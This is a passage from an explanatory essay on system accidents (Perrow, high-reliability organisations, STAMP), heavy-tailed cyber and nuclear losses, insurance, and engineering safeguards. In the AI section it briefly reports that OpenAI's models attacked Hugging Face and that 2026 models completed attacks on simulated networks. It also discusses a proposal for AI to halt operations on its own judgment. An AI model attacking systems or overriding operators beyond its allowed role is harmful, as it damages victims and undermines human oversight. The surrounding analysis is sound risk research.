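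Interactions are linear when they follow the planned sequence or are at least easy to see. They predominate even in the most complex systems, so the difference is one of degree. Perrow sorted industries by both properties:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly linear interactions | Dams, power grids, railways | Assembly lines, post offices |
| More complex interactions | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft | Mines, universities, research firms |

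Normal accidents belong in the lower left cell. Power grids might now belong there too, judging by the Iberian blackout of 2025, in which the generators' own protection systems pushed the voltage even higher.

Perrow wrote that "normal" in "normal accident" describes a property of the system and is "not a statement of frequency". He thought normal accidents were rare, but that their rarity was little comfort if one could be a catastrophe.

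### Local judgement or central control

Complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. When failures interact unexpectedly, the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to depart from the manual, because it may not cover the situation. When a disturbance spreads within seconds, everyone must carry out a rehearsed response immediately, which requires central control. A university mainly faces the first problem and can leave decisions to its departments, while a dam mainly faces the second and can be run centrally. A nuclear plant faces both problems and needs both arrangements, but Perrow "could not find a way to have both".

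A rule that favoured operators' judgement over automation would help in some emergencies and do harm in others. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode the automatic cooling and made the accident worse. On the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew cut power to the motor that was pushing the plane's nose down and landed safely.

### Were Chernobyl and Bhopal normal accidents?

*Normal Accidents* (2000), MIT Technology Review's review of the second edition of Perrow's book, described Chernobyl and Bhopal as perfect confirmations of his warnings. Princeton University Press's summary of the book, also titled *Normal Accidents*, cites the test at Chernobyl as an example of a precaution that helped cause an accident.

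Perrow later disagreed. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster to failures of management, which complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. In a normal accident, he wrote, everyone tries very hard to be safe. The summary of his *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) had linked Fukushima to normal accidents. In November 2012 the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, which may explain why his view changed.

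The stricter definition leaves few clear examples, because investigators can nearly always find a manager who ignored something. Even Three Mile Island might not qualify, since the company that built the reactor had not passed on its engineers' warnings about a similar failure at Davis-Besse.

It also complicates Perrow's best-known successful prediction. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. But he later said that Chernobyl was not the kind of accident his theory described, so it did not confirm the theory.

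### Organisations with good safety records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These organisations study every near miss and seek several explanations for anything odd. A small group always watches the state of the whole operation. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can halt the work.

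This suggests that an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma by setting its goals and habits centrally but leaving urgent decisions to the people on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

That works because there is little other traffic around a carrier, so calling off a landing at sea is nearly always safe, according to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). At busy airports, pilots who called off a landing have come too close to aircraft that they could not have known were taking off from a crossing runway. A driverless car that stops at a dark traffic light is more like a plane at a busy airport, because whether stopping is harmless depends on what the other cars are doing.

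Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the organisations in these studies disprove Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited connections between them and spaced aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flights in bad weather.

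Choosing organisations for their good records also makes it hard to tell good practice from luck. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 5 percent chance of a disaster every year. About 77 of them would go 50 years without one, purely by luck. A researcher who visited only those 77 would probably find some habits they had in common, but would have to visit the others too to tell whether those habits had helped.

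The definition of a highly reliable organisation is also loose. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that a dangerous plant could arguably fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with one catastrophe a day would meet the definition.

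### When a safeguard causes the accident

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses from the handling of nuclear weapons. He argued that redundancy can make a system more complex and so undermine the safety it was meant to provide. But near misses are ambiguous evidence because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, they can be interpreted as lucky escapes or as signs that defences worked.

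Perrow describes a false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command, that supports both readings. NORAD tested its lines to the command posts by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. A 46-cent chip failed and changed the zero to a two. The line test had caused an alarm, but officers recognised it as false because independent sensors, the satellites and radar, showed no missiles.

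In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in a reactor near Detroit broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never fully recovered.

A simple model shows when another safeguard stops helping. Suppose a plant needs its protection once a year. Each protective system independently fails to respond one time in 100, and each also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an accident by itself. With n systems, the yearly chance of an accident is roughly:

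P(accident) = 0.01ⁿ + 0.0001 n

In a hypothetical example, a system with one safeguard has about 101 accidents in 10,000 years, and a system with two has about 3. Adding a third safeguard barely changes the number, and adding a fourth raises it to 4. The second safeguard therefore greatly improves safety, while the fourth does harm. Real figures are difficult to find because accidents caused by safeguards are often the ones nobody anticipated.

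Overconfidence in redundancy can add to the harm. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, managers relied partly on a second rubber seal in case the first failed in the cold, but both failed. Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy protects against random part failures but not against design errors.

### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson and colleagues think that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both wrongly assume that an accident needs a failed part. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its parts met their specifications. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, which its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

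Leveson's approach, called STAMP, treats such accidents as failures of control. An analyst begins with the losses to avoid and works out which states of the whole system, called hazards, could lead to them. For each hazard, the analyst sets a constraint, a rule the system must never break. The analyst then asks who enforces the constraint, what they need to know, and how their understanding of the situation could be wrong.

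The fleet in the earlier queue example, with 800 driverless taxis and 20 remote assistants, can serve as an illustration. The loss is a patient who dies because an ambulance arrives late. The hazard is that cars stand in traffic lanes and nobody can promptly move them. The constraint is that no more cars may need help than the assistants can promptly answer. Several people and programs share the work of enforcing it:

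| Who is in control | What they must do | How they can be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car's software | Wait only where others can pass | It doesn't know that hundreds of other cars are waiting too |
| Remote assistants | Answer before a stopped car becomes an obstacle | They see separate requests, not which car is blocking an ambulance |
| The fleet's manager | Keep requests below what the assistants can answer | The queue looks normal until it suddenly grows |
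| City dispatchers | Tell the company which streets to clear | They assume the hotline works when the assistants are overloaded |

The ambulance may be late even if every part in the table works as specified. The analysis also shows that the system lacks a control to adjust the number of cars on the road based on how often they request help.

In the earlier example, 560 cars ended up standing still. If the company limited the number of cars driving, it would send those 560 to the kerb before they got stuck, and the other 240 would keep driving. The company would have to act within minutes and monitor requests per car, because the length of the queue reveals the problem too late. The analyst also has to examine this new control, because some cars might have to cross dark intersections to reach a parking space, and someone could send the command to park by mistake.

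Perrow's *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) recommends splitting systems into units with monitored links between them, so he and Leveson differ mainly over dangerous systems that cannot be split up. Perrow would have abandoned existing nuclear plants because they could not be split up, whereas Leveson and colleagues consider his conclusion too pessimistic.

### Can evidence refute these theories?

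"Inevitable" means little without a rate. If a plant has the same chance p of a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

This approaches 1 for any p above zero. If p is 1 percent, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 69 years. If p is one in a million, that takes about 693,000 years. A catastrophe is inevitable at both plants if they run forever, but the risk is significant in practice only at the first. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who concluded that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the expected wait is much longer than the system's life.

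Perrow's theory can be tested if it predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than other systems with similar hazards. Leveson and colleagues think the record contradicts that prediction. When they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crashed, while mining, which Perrow considered fairly loosely coupled, had always been dangerous.

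The weapons record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the chance of an accidental detonation had been 1 percent a year, there would still have been a slightly better than even chance of going 60 years without one. The airline record is much stronger evidence because it covers so many flights. On mining, Perrow could reply that most accidents come from ordinary failures, which his theory does not cover.

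He also admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity and tight coupling partly from its accidents, which would make the argument circular. A fair test would rate the complexity and coupling of individual designs before anyone looked at their accident records. Leveson and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they accept that complexity tends to raise risk and object mainly to giving a whole industry one rating.

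The high-reliability theory can escape refutation in a different way. Shrivastava and colleagues try to reconcile it with Perrow's theory by considering how organisations change over time. Even in a good organisation, people gradually stray from written procedures because the shortcuts work. They then lack the close coordination they need when something unusual happens. Scott Snook used this "practical drift" to explain how two American jets shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq after more than three years of safe daily operations.

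The explanation is plausible, but it lets defenders of the theory say after any accident that the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure the drift beforehand and show that it predicts accidents.

Leveson's approach has the same weakness when used to explain past accidents, since an analyst can describe any accident as a failure to enforce some constraint. But evidence could refute the claim that engineers who use it as a design method find more hazards and have fewer accidents. Leveson and colleagues describe several applications, including one to NASA's shuttle programme, but do not compare accident rates.

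They also cite SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding. In its first 45 years, no submarine was lost through a failure of hull integrity. This is good evidence that strict control can work, but SUBSAFE is older than STAMP, has a narrow aim and faces no commercial competition.

### What these theories imply for AI

Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to increase the number of normal accidents because it makes systems harder for operators to understand. One of their examples comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers used controllers that adjusted their own settings from incoming data. Some worked steadily for a long time and then suddenly made the equipment oscillate. During the steady period, the data contained too little information to determine the right settings, so the settings drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller became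 stable again. An operator would therefore have been wrong to take the long steady period as a sign that the controller was safe.

They are also wary of tools that explain an AI's failures. At Three Mile Island, conflicting pressure gauges confused the operators, and a wrong explanation from an AI could do the same.

Dietterich argues that people should use AI in high-risk work only where the organisation around it can become highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and got 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. An organisation could cope with that many false alarms if staff checked each one, but an officer whose body camera raised an alarm could not check it while facing an armed suspect.

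Dietterich's advice may be hard to follow. La Porte and Paula Consolini described people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and nobody knows that much about a large learned model. Dietterich recommends combining diverse models, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. He also wants AI to halt operations when it detects overconfidence or complacency in the staff. That assumes halting is safe, which it was not for the taxis in San Francisco.

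In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's approach to AI. AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart. They argue that a good score describes one component, while safety depends on the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. In one example, a US health-care model used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had incurred lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

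Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal were foreseeable, and that people knew the risks but organisations had social, political and economic reasons not to act. Perrow took the same view in 2012, and the warning signs that OpenAI missed before its models attacked Hugging Face fit the same pattern. But ignored warnings may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster.

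## How often do very large failures happen, and can they be insured?

Perrow thought that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe, but he did not estimate how often. Insurers need that rate to set prices, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs it too. It is hard to estimate from past losses because a few events account for most of the damage from cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

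### Ten times larger, five times rarer

Above some minimum size, many heavy-tailed losses roughly follow a power law:

P(loss greater than x) is proportional to x^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer (10²). If a is 0.7, it is only about five times rarer (10^0.7).

This difference determines whether the losses have a finite mean. Losses can be grouped into bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. If a is 0.7, each band has a fifth as many losses as the one below it, but they are ten times as large, so the band adds twice as much to the total. The contributions keep doubling with each higher band, so the mean is infinite. If a is 2, each band adds only a tenth as much as the one below it, and the mean is finite. The mean is finite only when a is greater than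 1.

There is only so much to lose, so the true mean loss must be finite. But for exponents below 1, it depends almost entirely on the maximum possible loss, which nobody knows. The average of past losses doesn't help much either. If the exponent a is 0.7, a record with ten times as many events typically has about 27 times the total loss, so the average loss per event nearly triples. Someone who kept records for long enough would think the events were getting worse even if nothing had changed.

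### What exponent fits the data?

The best-known early estimate of the tail exponent for cyber losses comes from *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008). The paper covers 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which mostly American organisations lost personal data. For incidents that exposed more than about 70,000 people, the exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the proportion of large ones hardly changed. The exponent was about the same for companies, universities, governments and medical institutions.

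These figures count stolen identities, not money. If the cost of an incident rose only with the square root of the number of people affected, an exponent of 0.7 for identities would become 1.4 for dollars, and the mean cost would be finite.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used dollar losses from a commercial database and got exponent estimates mostly below 0.5, an even heavier tail. Of the database's 132,126 events, only 3,792 had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis. Companies often keep such losses quiet, and the estimated exponent can be too low when small losses are missing. Only six of the usable losses involved industrial controls (the category that includes power plants, factories and cars), too few to estimate the tail for that category.

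*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites other studies of cyber losses that found exponents between 0.6 and 0.7. It also gives exponents of around 0.9 for marine losses at a French insurer and close to 1 for fire losses. Cyber risk therefore seems to be within the range of risks that insurers already handle, but at the extreme end.

Nuclear accidents have a similar pattern. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 accidents since 1946, counting $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster made up nearly 60 percent of the total. Accidents became less frequent over the decades, and after Three Mile Island the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5. But the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. Better safety may have done more to prevent moderate accidents than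 the largest ones, although plants may also have begun to report more small accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of a nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years. They warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

Nuclear engineers normally estimate risk from the bottom up, listing the ways a plant can fail and giving each a probability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) argues that this method largely underestimates losses. Defenders of the method reply that many such analyses were meant to cover only part of the risk, such as failures that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence, but an analysis limited to internal failures leaves out events like the earthquake and tsunami that struck Fukushima.

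### An estimate from insurance claims

The newest estimate for cyber risk focuses on events that hit several organisations at once. For *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for losses with a shared cause. The model linked over 5,000 claims to more than 150 such events. People checked 300 of the linked claims and found four errors.

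Henderson and colleagues measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from that year. The exponent relating size to frequency was 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The largest event in their data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They assumed that an event of that size costs $2 billion and extrapolated to events larger than any observed. The last column below divides each loss by its return period, the average wait between events of at least that size.

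| Size compared with MOVEit | Assumed loss | Return period | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Loss per year of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

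Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging. Five natural disasters in the past 20 years have each cost more than $100 billion, two of them more than $200 billion, and the insurance market survived. A cyber event of that size every two centuries would be a smaller burden.

In the last column, the rarest events add the most to the average yearly cost, but the claims contain no direct evidence about them. For the two largest event sizes, the spread of the estimate is several times the estimate.

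### How far can anyone trust the exponent?

Even with perfect records, a few events give only a rough estimate of the exponent. Its standard error is about the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 24 events and a true exponent of 0.7, an analyst could get an estimate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0. At 0.4, an event 100 times larger is about six times rarer, and at 1.0 it is 100 times rarer.

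A single event can also change the estimated exponent. Fukushima's share of all nuclear damage would by itself suggest 0.4, according to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), while the fit to all accidents since 1980 gives 0.55.

The power law may be the wrong curve. Henderson and colleagues also tried a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster and whose mean is finite. It fitted slightly better, but not by enough to choose between them. The two curves can look nearly the same over the range of observed sizes and still give very different probabilities for a trillion-dollar loss.

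Very large disasters may be rarer than the power law predicts, because people react to a disaster while it is happening. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that were still unaffected switched off their computers by hand. But some very large disasters may also be worse than the trend among smaller ones suggests. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest radioactive releases form a cluster well above the trend, perhaps because an accident that passes a certain point becomes uncontrollable. They call such events "dragon-kings". Their test for radiation used only 15 accidents, and the evidence for dragon-kings in accident costs was weaker.

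All these methods assume that the future will resemble the period in the data. The insurance claims end in 2024, before the AI models of 2026 completed attacks on simulated networks that earlier models had failed to complete. If AI makes attacks more frequent, losses of every size become more common, even if the exponent stays the same. If AI lets attackers hit many more victims at once, the exponent may change too.

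### What the largest failures cost

A curve fitted to past losses is only as reliable as the loss figures, and published figures for the same event can differ by a factor of three or more. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) collected 93 estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each with losses of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Many of the estimates come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which may have copied one another. For the 1998 Chernobyl virus, the only source gave a cost between $250 million and "several billion". Johansmeyer settled on $1 billion and conceded that this was little more than guesswork.

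For NotPetya, he used the White House's figure of $10 billion and rejected a range of $3 billion to $57 billion given by two researchers at the think tank RAND. The White House figure has become standard, partly because the press has repeated it so often.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Losses averaged $44 million per company, $143 million per airline and $6 million per manufacturer. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, relied on its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses and on past data about cloud services, according to Claims Journal (2024).

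Johansmeyer preferred an estimate of $1.7 billion, based on work by the analytics firm Cyence, because he thought Parametrix's total conflicted with insurers' estimates of what they would pay. The conflict is not obvious. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CIO Dive reported that another analytics firm, CyberCube, expected insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, a range that includes all of Parametrix's.

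The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack at £1.9 billion, with a modelled range of £1.6–2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). Its analysts add up six kinds of cost, including lost business, rebuilding computers and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

These sums are small beside the scenarios in two studies that the insurance market Lloyd's of London commissioned, both of which Johansmeyer cites:

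| Event or scenario | Estimate | Who made it | Did it happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | White House | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | Parametrix | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1.7 billion | Johansmeyer, from Cyence | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Yes |
| Attack that blacks out the northeastern United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | Study for Lloyd's, 2015 | No |
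| Attack on the global financial system | $3.5 trillion over five years | Study for Lloyd's, 2023 | No |

Scenario modellers assume that an attack succeeds and estimate its cost, so a large estimate is not evidence that such an attack is likely or even feasible. Estimates also vary widely between modellers. Henderson and colleagues cite another study of six extreme cyber scenarios, in which the worst cost $35 billion, a hundredth of the largest Lloyd's figure.

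A scenario can still help an insurer check whether it could pay for a loss, but the insurer needs the exponent to estimate how often such a loss would happen. The $3.5 trillion scenario is 350 times as costly as NotPetya. A loss of that size would be about 76 times rarer than one like NotPetya if the exponent is 0.74, but over 1,000 times rarer if it is 1.2.

Johansmeyer finds the historical record less alarming. About four fifths of the losses in his list of cyber catastrophes date from 1998 to 2004, and losses in even the worst year, 2003, were less than half those from natural disasters in 2024. But his figures for the two costliest events, the SoBig and MyDoom viruses, rely on estimates from Mi2g, a firm that other experts accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g exaggerated, past cyber catastrophes cost less than the list suggests, and losses have fallen less since 2004 than they appear to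 have.

### What a clean record can prove

None of the 24 events cost more than $100 billion, even after adjustment for inflation. A simple rule gives an estimate of how high the probability of such a loss could still be. If something has a probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the 95 percent upper bound on p.

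If a 27-year record contains no loss above $100 billion, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such losses is about 3/27 per year, or one every nine years. The record is therefore good evidence against a $100 billion cyberattack happening every few years, but not against one happening every 20 years.

The same rule limits what testing can show. Designers of life-critical systems may aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, they would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli use this kind of arithmetic to argue that experiments can't establish such reliability. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 34 years, but only if the conditions were realistic and nobody changed the software in the meantime.

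Running many copies of a system also doesn't provide more evidence about faults that stop them all at once. Suppose 4,000 driverless cars share one program and drive for a year without a serious failure. For faults that strike each car separately, that is 4,000 vehicle-years of evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about one per car every 1,300 years. For failures of the whole fleet, such as those caused by a bad update or the loss of a central computer, it is only one fleet-year, and the upper bound is three failures a year. Showing that the fleet stops less than once a century would take 300 years without such a failure.

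Shared faults with local triggers, like the one in the 737 MAX, are easier to find early. Engineers can also rule out certain failures by examining a design. The arithmetic shows only that a record of safe operation can't replace that examination.

### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Insurance depends on customers not all having their losses in the same year. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $20 million would be enough in more than 99.8 percent of years. Now suppose all the companies run the same software, and the only danger is a fault that has a 1 percent chance per year of hitting all of them at once. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

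Investors have to keep that money available, and they want a return on it. If they ask for 5 percent a year, independent customers pay about $11,000 each, while customers who share the same software pay about $60,000 each for the same cover. Selling more policies to customers who share software only increases the insurer's loss in a bad year. Insurers call this problem accumulation, and they struggle to see it in advance because two customers in different countries and industries may depend on the same cloud service.

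A heavy tail can spoil the benefit of pooling even when the losses are independent. When a pool of n customers has a terrible year, usually one of them has suffered a gigantic loss. For large x, this gives:

P(average loss in the pool greater than x) ≈ n^(1−a) × P(one customer's loss greater than x)

A pool of 100 customers is 100 times less likely than a single customer to have an average loss above x if a is 2, but four times more likely if a is 0.7. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), researchers had established that cyber losses are heavy-tailed but had not yet given insurers a proven way to judge when such risks are worth pooling.

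Insurers protect themselves from the infinite mean by limiting what a policy pays, so the customer bears any loss above the limit. Parametrix expected insurance to cover so little of the CrowdStrike losses because policy limits were low and many large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves.

Another approach is parametric insurance, which pays according to an index rather than the customer's actual loss. For example, a policy might pay a fixed sum for each hour a cloud service is down. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) proposes combining it with traditional insurance, which may be impossible to offer in full when the expected loss is infinite. The index is easier to model and payment is quick, but the amount may differ greatly from the customer's loss. Accumulation also remains a problem, since one cloud outage would trigger every policy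 tied to that service.

Insurers also commonly exclude war, which can cause many large losses at once. This exclusion is hard to apply to cyberattacks. NotPetya's main target was Ukraine, but it also hit Maersk, a company with no part in the conflict. If an insurer excludes attacks by states, someone has to establish who the attacker was, and for the British power plant that stopped for four days, only a suspicion is public. A broad exclusion would keep the insurer solvent but leave customers without cover for some of the attacks they fear most.

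### Who pays for the rest?

Some people want a state backstop for the most extreme losses, in which the government would promise to pay above a certain threshold. Insurers could then sell more cover, because they would know the most they could lose. *If Cyber Is Uninsurable, the United States Has a Major Strategy Problem* points out that American cyber strategy already relies on insurers, although they are short of capital and still worry about systemic risk.

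Johansmeyer thinks a backstop may be premature, since past cyber losses were well within what insurers and the economy can absorb. A public guarantee might also discourage private investors from entering the market. But the 27 years of losses he relies on don't rule out a far larger one. Governments may also end up paying without having planned to. After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company's suppliers, as Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reported. With a backstop agreed beforehand, the government could at least charge for the protection and require customers to take precautions.

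A government that guaranteed all losses above a threshold would find it hard to calculate the right charge, because it would have to guess the largest possible loss. Wheatley and colleagues did a similar calculation for nuclear accidents. They put the average yearly damage worldwide at about $1.5 billion if Fukushima is about the worst that can happen, and at about $5.5 billion if the worst is ten times as costly.

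Nuclear power also offers a precedent for limiting liability. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that this arrangement can compensate victims quickly, but that the cap does not limit the harm itself. If an accident did $100 billion of damage and the cap were $15 billion, taxpayers or the victims would bear the other $85 billion.

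A cap therefore works as a subsidy that grows with the size of the possible disaster, and it gives the operator less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Wheatley and colleagues would instead make operators liable through a bond, money set aside in advance to pay for an accident. That would strengthen the incentive to prevent accidents, but hardly any operator could set aside enough for another Fukushima, which Wheatley and colleagues estimate cost over $160 billion.

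Kierans and colleagues suggest that a government could offer a similar cap on liability to AI developers that submit to certification and document their safety work, which would give companies a reason to accept otherwise voluntary rules. They also want to adopt the nuclear rule that operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' own security was inadequate.

The nuclear arrangement is easier to apply because a reactor has one operator and radiation can usually be traced to its source. If an attacker used one company's AI model to exploit a flaw in another company's software and stopped a thousand water plants, a court would have to divide the blame among the attacker, both companies and the utilities that had never changed their default passwords.

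## What keeps one failure from becoming a catastrophe?

Insurance and liability rules determine who pays after a thousand water plants stop. Engineers have several ways to ensure that far fewer plants stop, or to keep water flowing in the affected towns. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and some conflict with one another.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

A supplier that releases an update in stages installs it on a small share of machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working. If the supplier starts with 1 percent of 8 million computers and notices the crashes before the next stage, a faulty file like CrowdStrike's crashes 80,000 computers instead of all 8 million.

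This works best for faults that appear immediately. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 10,000 per day. The chance that a test group of n machines shows no crash in a day is:

P(no crash) = (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If an update causes a fault on one machine in 10,000, a trial on 100 machines before wider release has a 99 percent chance of missing it. A trial on 30,000 machines reduces that chance to 5 percent. A trial of any size will miss a fault that appears only on a date after the trial ends, and someone who tampers with an update can delay the effect until then.

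With automatic rollback, each machine keeps the previous version of its software and returns to it if the new one has not passed a health check within a set time, such as five minutes. This needs no network connection, so it could have helped the computers that crashed in July 2024 before they could download a corrected file. But rollback reopens any security holes that the update closed.

Releasing a fix slowly also leaves such holes open. Suppose 1,000 towns need a security fix, and there is a one-in-500 chance that the fix disables every controller it reaches. Installing it everywhere at once disables two towns on average. Installing it in 100 towns a day, and halting if the first 100 fail, reduces that average to 0.2. But the towns still waiting go unprotected for 4,500 town-days. If attackers disable one in 1,000 unprotected towns each day, they disable about 4.5 towns during the wait,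 so immediate release is better on average. If they disable one in 10,000, staged release is better, with an average of 0.65 towns disabled by either the fix or attackers, compared with two for immediate release. Staged release also avoids the one-in-500 chance that the fix disables all 1,000 towns on the same day.

AI probably strengthens the case for releasing security fixes faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Defenders are also producing more fixes. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix over 1,000 flaws in government systems. Shortening the rollout stages from days to hours seems better than dropping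 them, since a hurried security fix caused Cloudflare's disruption of December 2025.

### Separate networks

Engineers can limit how far an intruder gets from one entry point by dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. The strictest version is a one-way device that sends readings out of a plant and lets nothing in. If a company's 50 sites can all reach one another, it has 1,225 links to guard. Allowing each site to reach only the control centre reduces that to 50. The same restriction on the Polish mobile network would have blocked the direct route from the wind farm to the heating plant.

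Separation also lets an owner stop one part of a system and keep the rest running. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the government took services offline as a precaution while payments continued, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The German utility in Landsberg kept supplying electricity when it lost its office computers. It is not public how much the network's design contributed in either case.

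Separating a network into zones makes work harder for people who need the blocked connections. A one-way device, for example, prevents a technician from repairing a controller remotely, so the company has to send someone to the site. Staff under time pressure tend to add exceptions, and each one is a possible route for an intruder. Separation also does not stop a faulty update that every zone accepts through an approved route.

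### A safety layer that software can't overrule

A relief valve, a spring-loaded brake or a circuit that cuts the power above a certain speed can prevent harm whatever the main controller does. Such devices protect against programming errors, intruders and bad outputs from a learned model. The two Therac machines are good evidence that they work, because both had the same software error but only the older one had hardware interlocks.

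Such a device may stand idle for years, so it can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and staff test the device every T years, the average probability that it's out of action is roughly:

P(out of action) = λT / 2

A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average is stuck 1 percent of the time if staff test it every year, and 5 percent if they test it every five years. Postponing the tests therefore makes the plant less safe without any visible change. But testing often requires stopping the plant, and a device that trips needlessly also stops it.

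The layer also has to be truly separate. At the Saudi petrochemical plant, the safety controllers, unlike a mechanical valve, were programmable, and intruders could reach them. A hardware limit also needs something simple to measure, such as pressure or speed, so it can't detect that a stopped taxi is blocking an ambulance.

### A second supplier

Programs written by different teams often fail on the same inputs, and so do AI models from different companies. Buying from two suppliers still protects against one supplier's bad update, as long as either product can do enough of the work alone.

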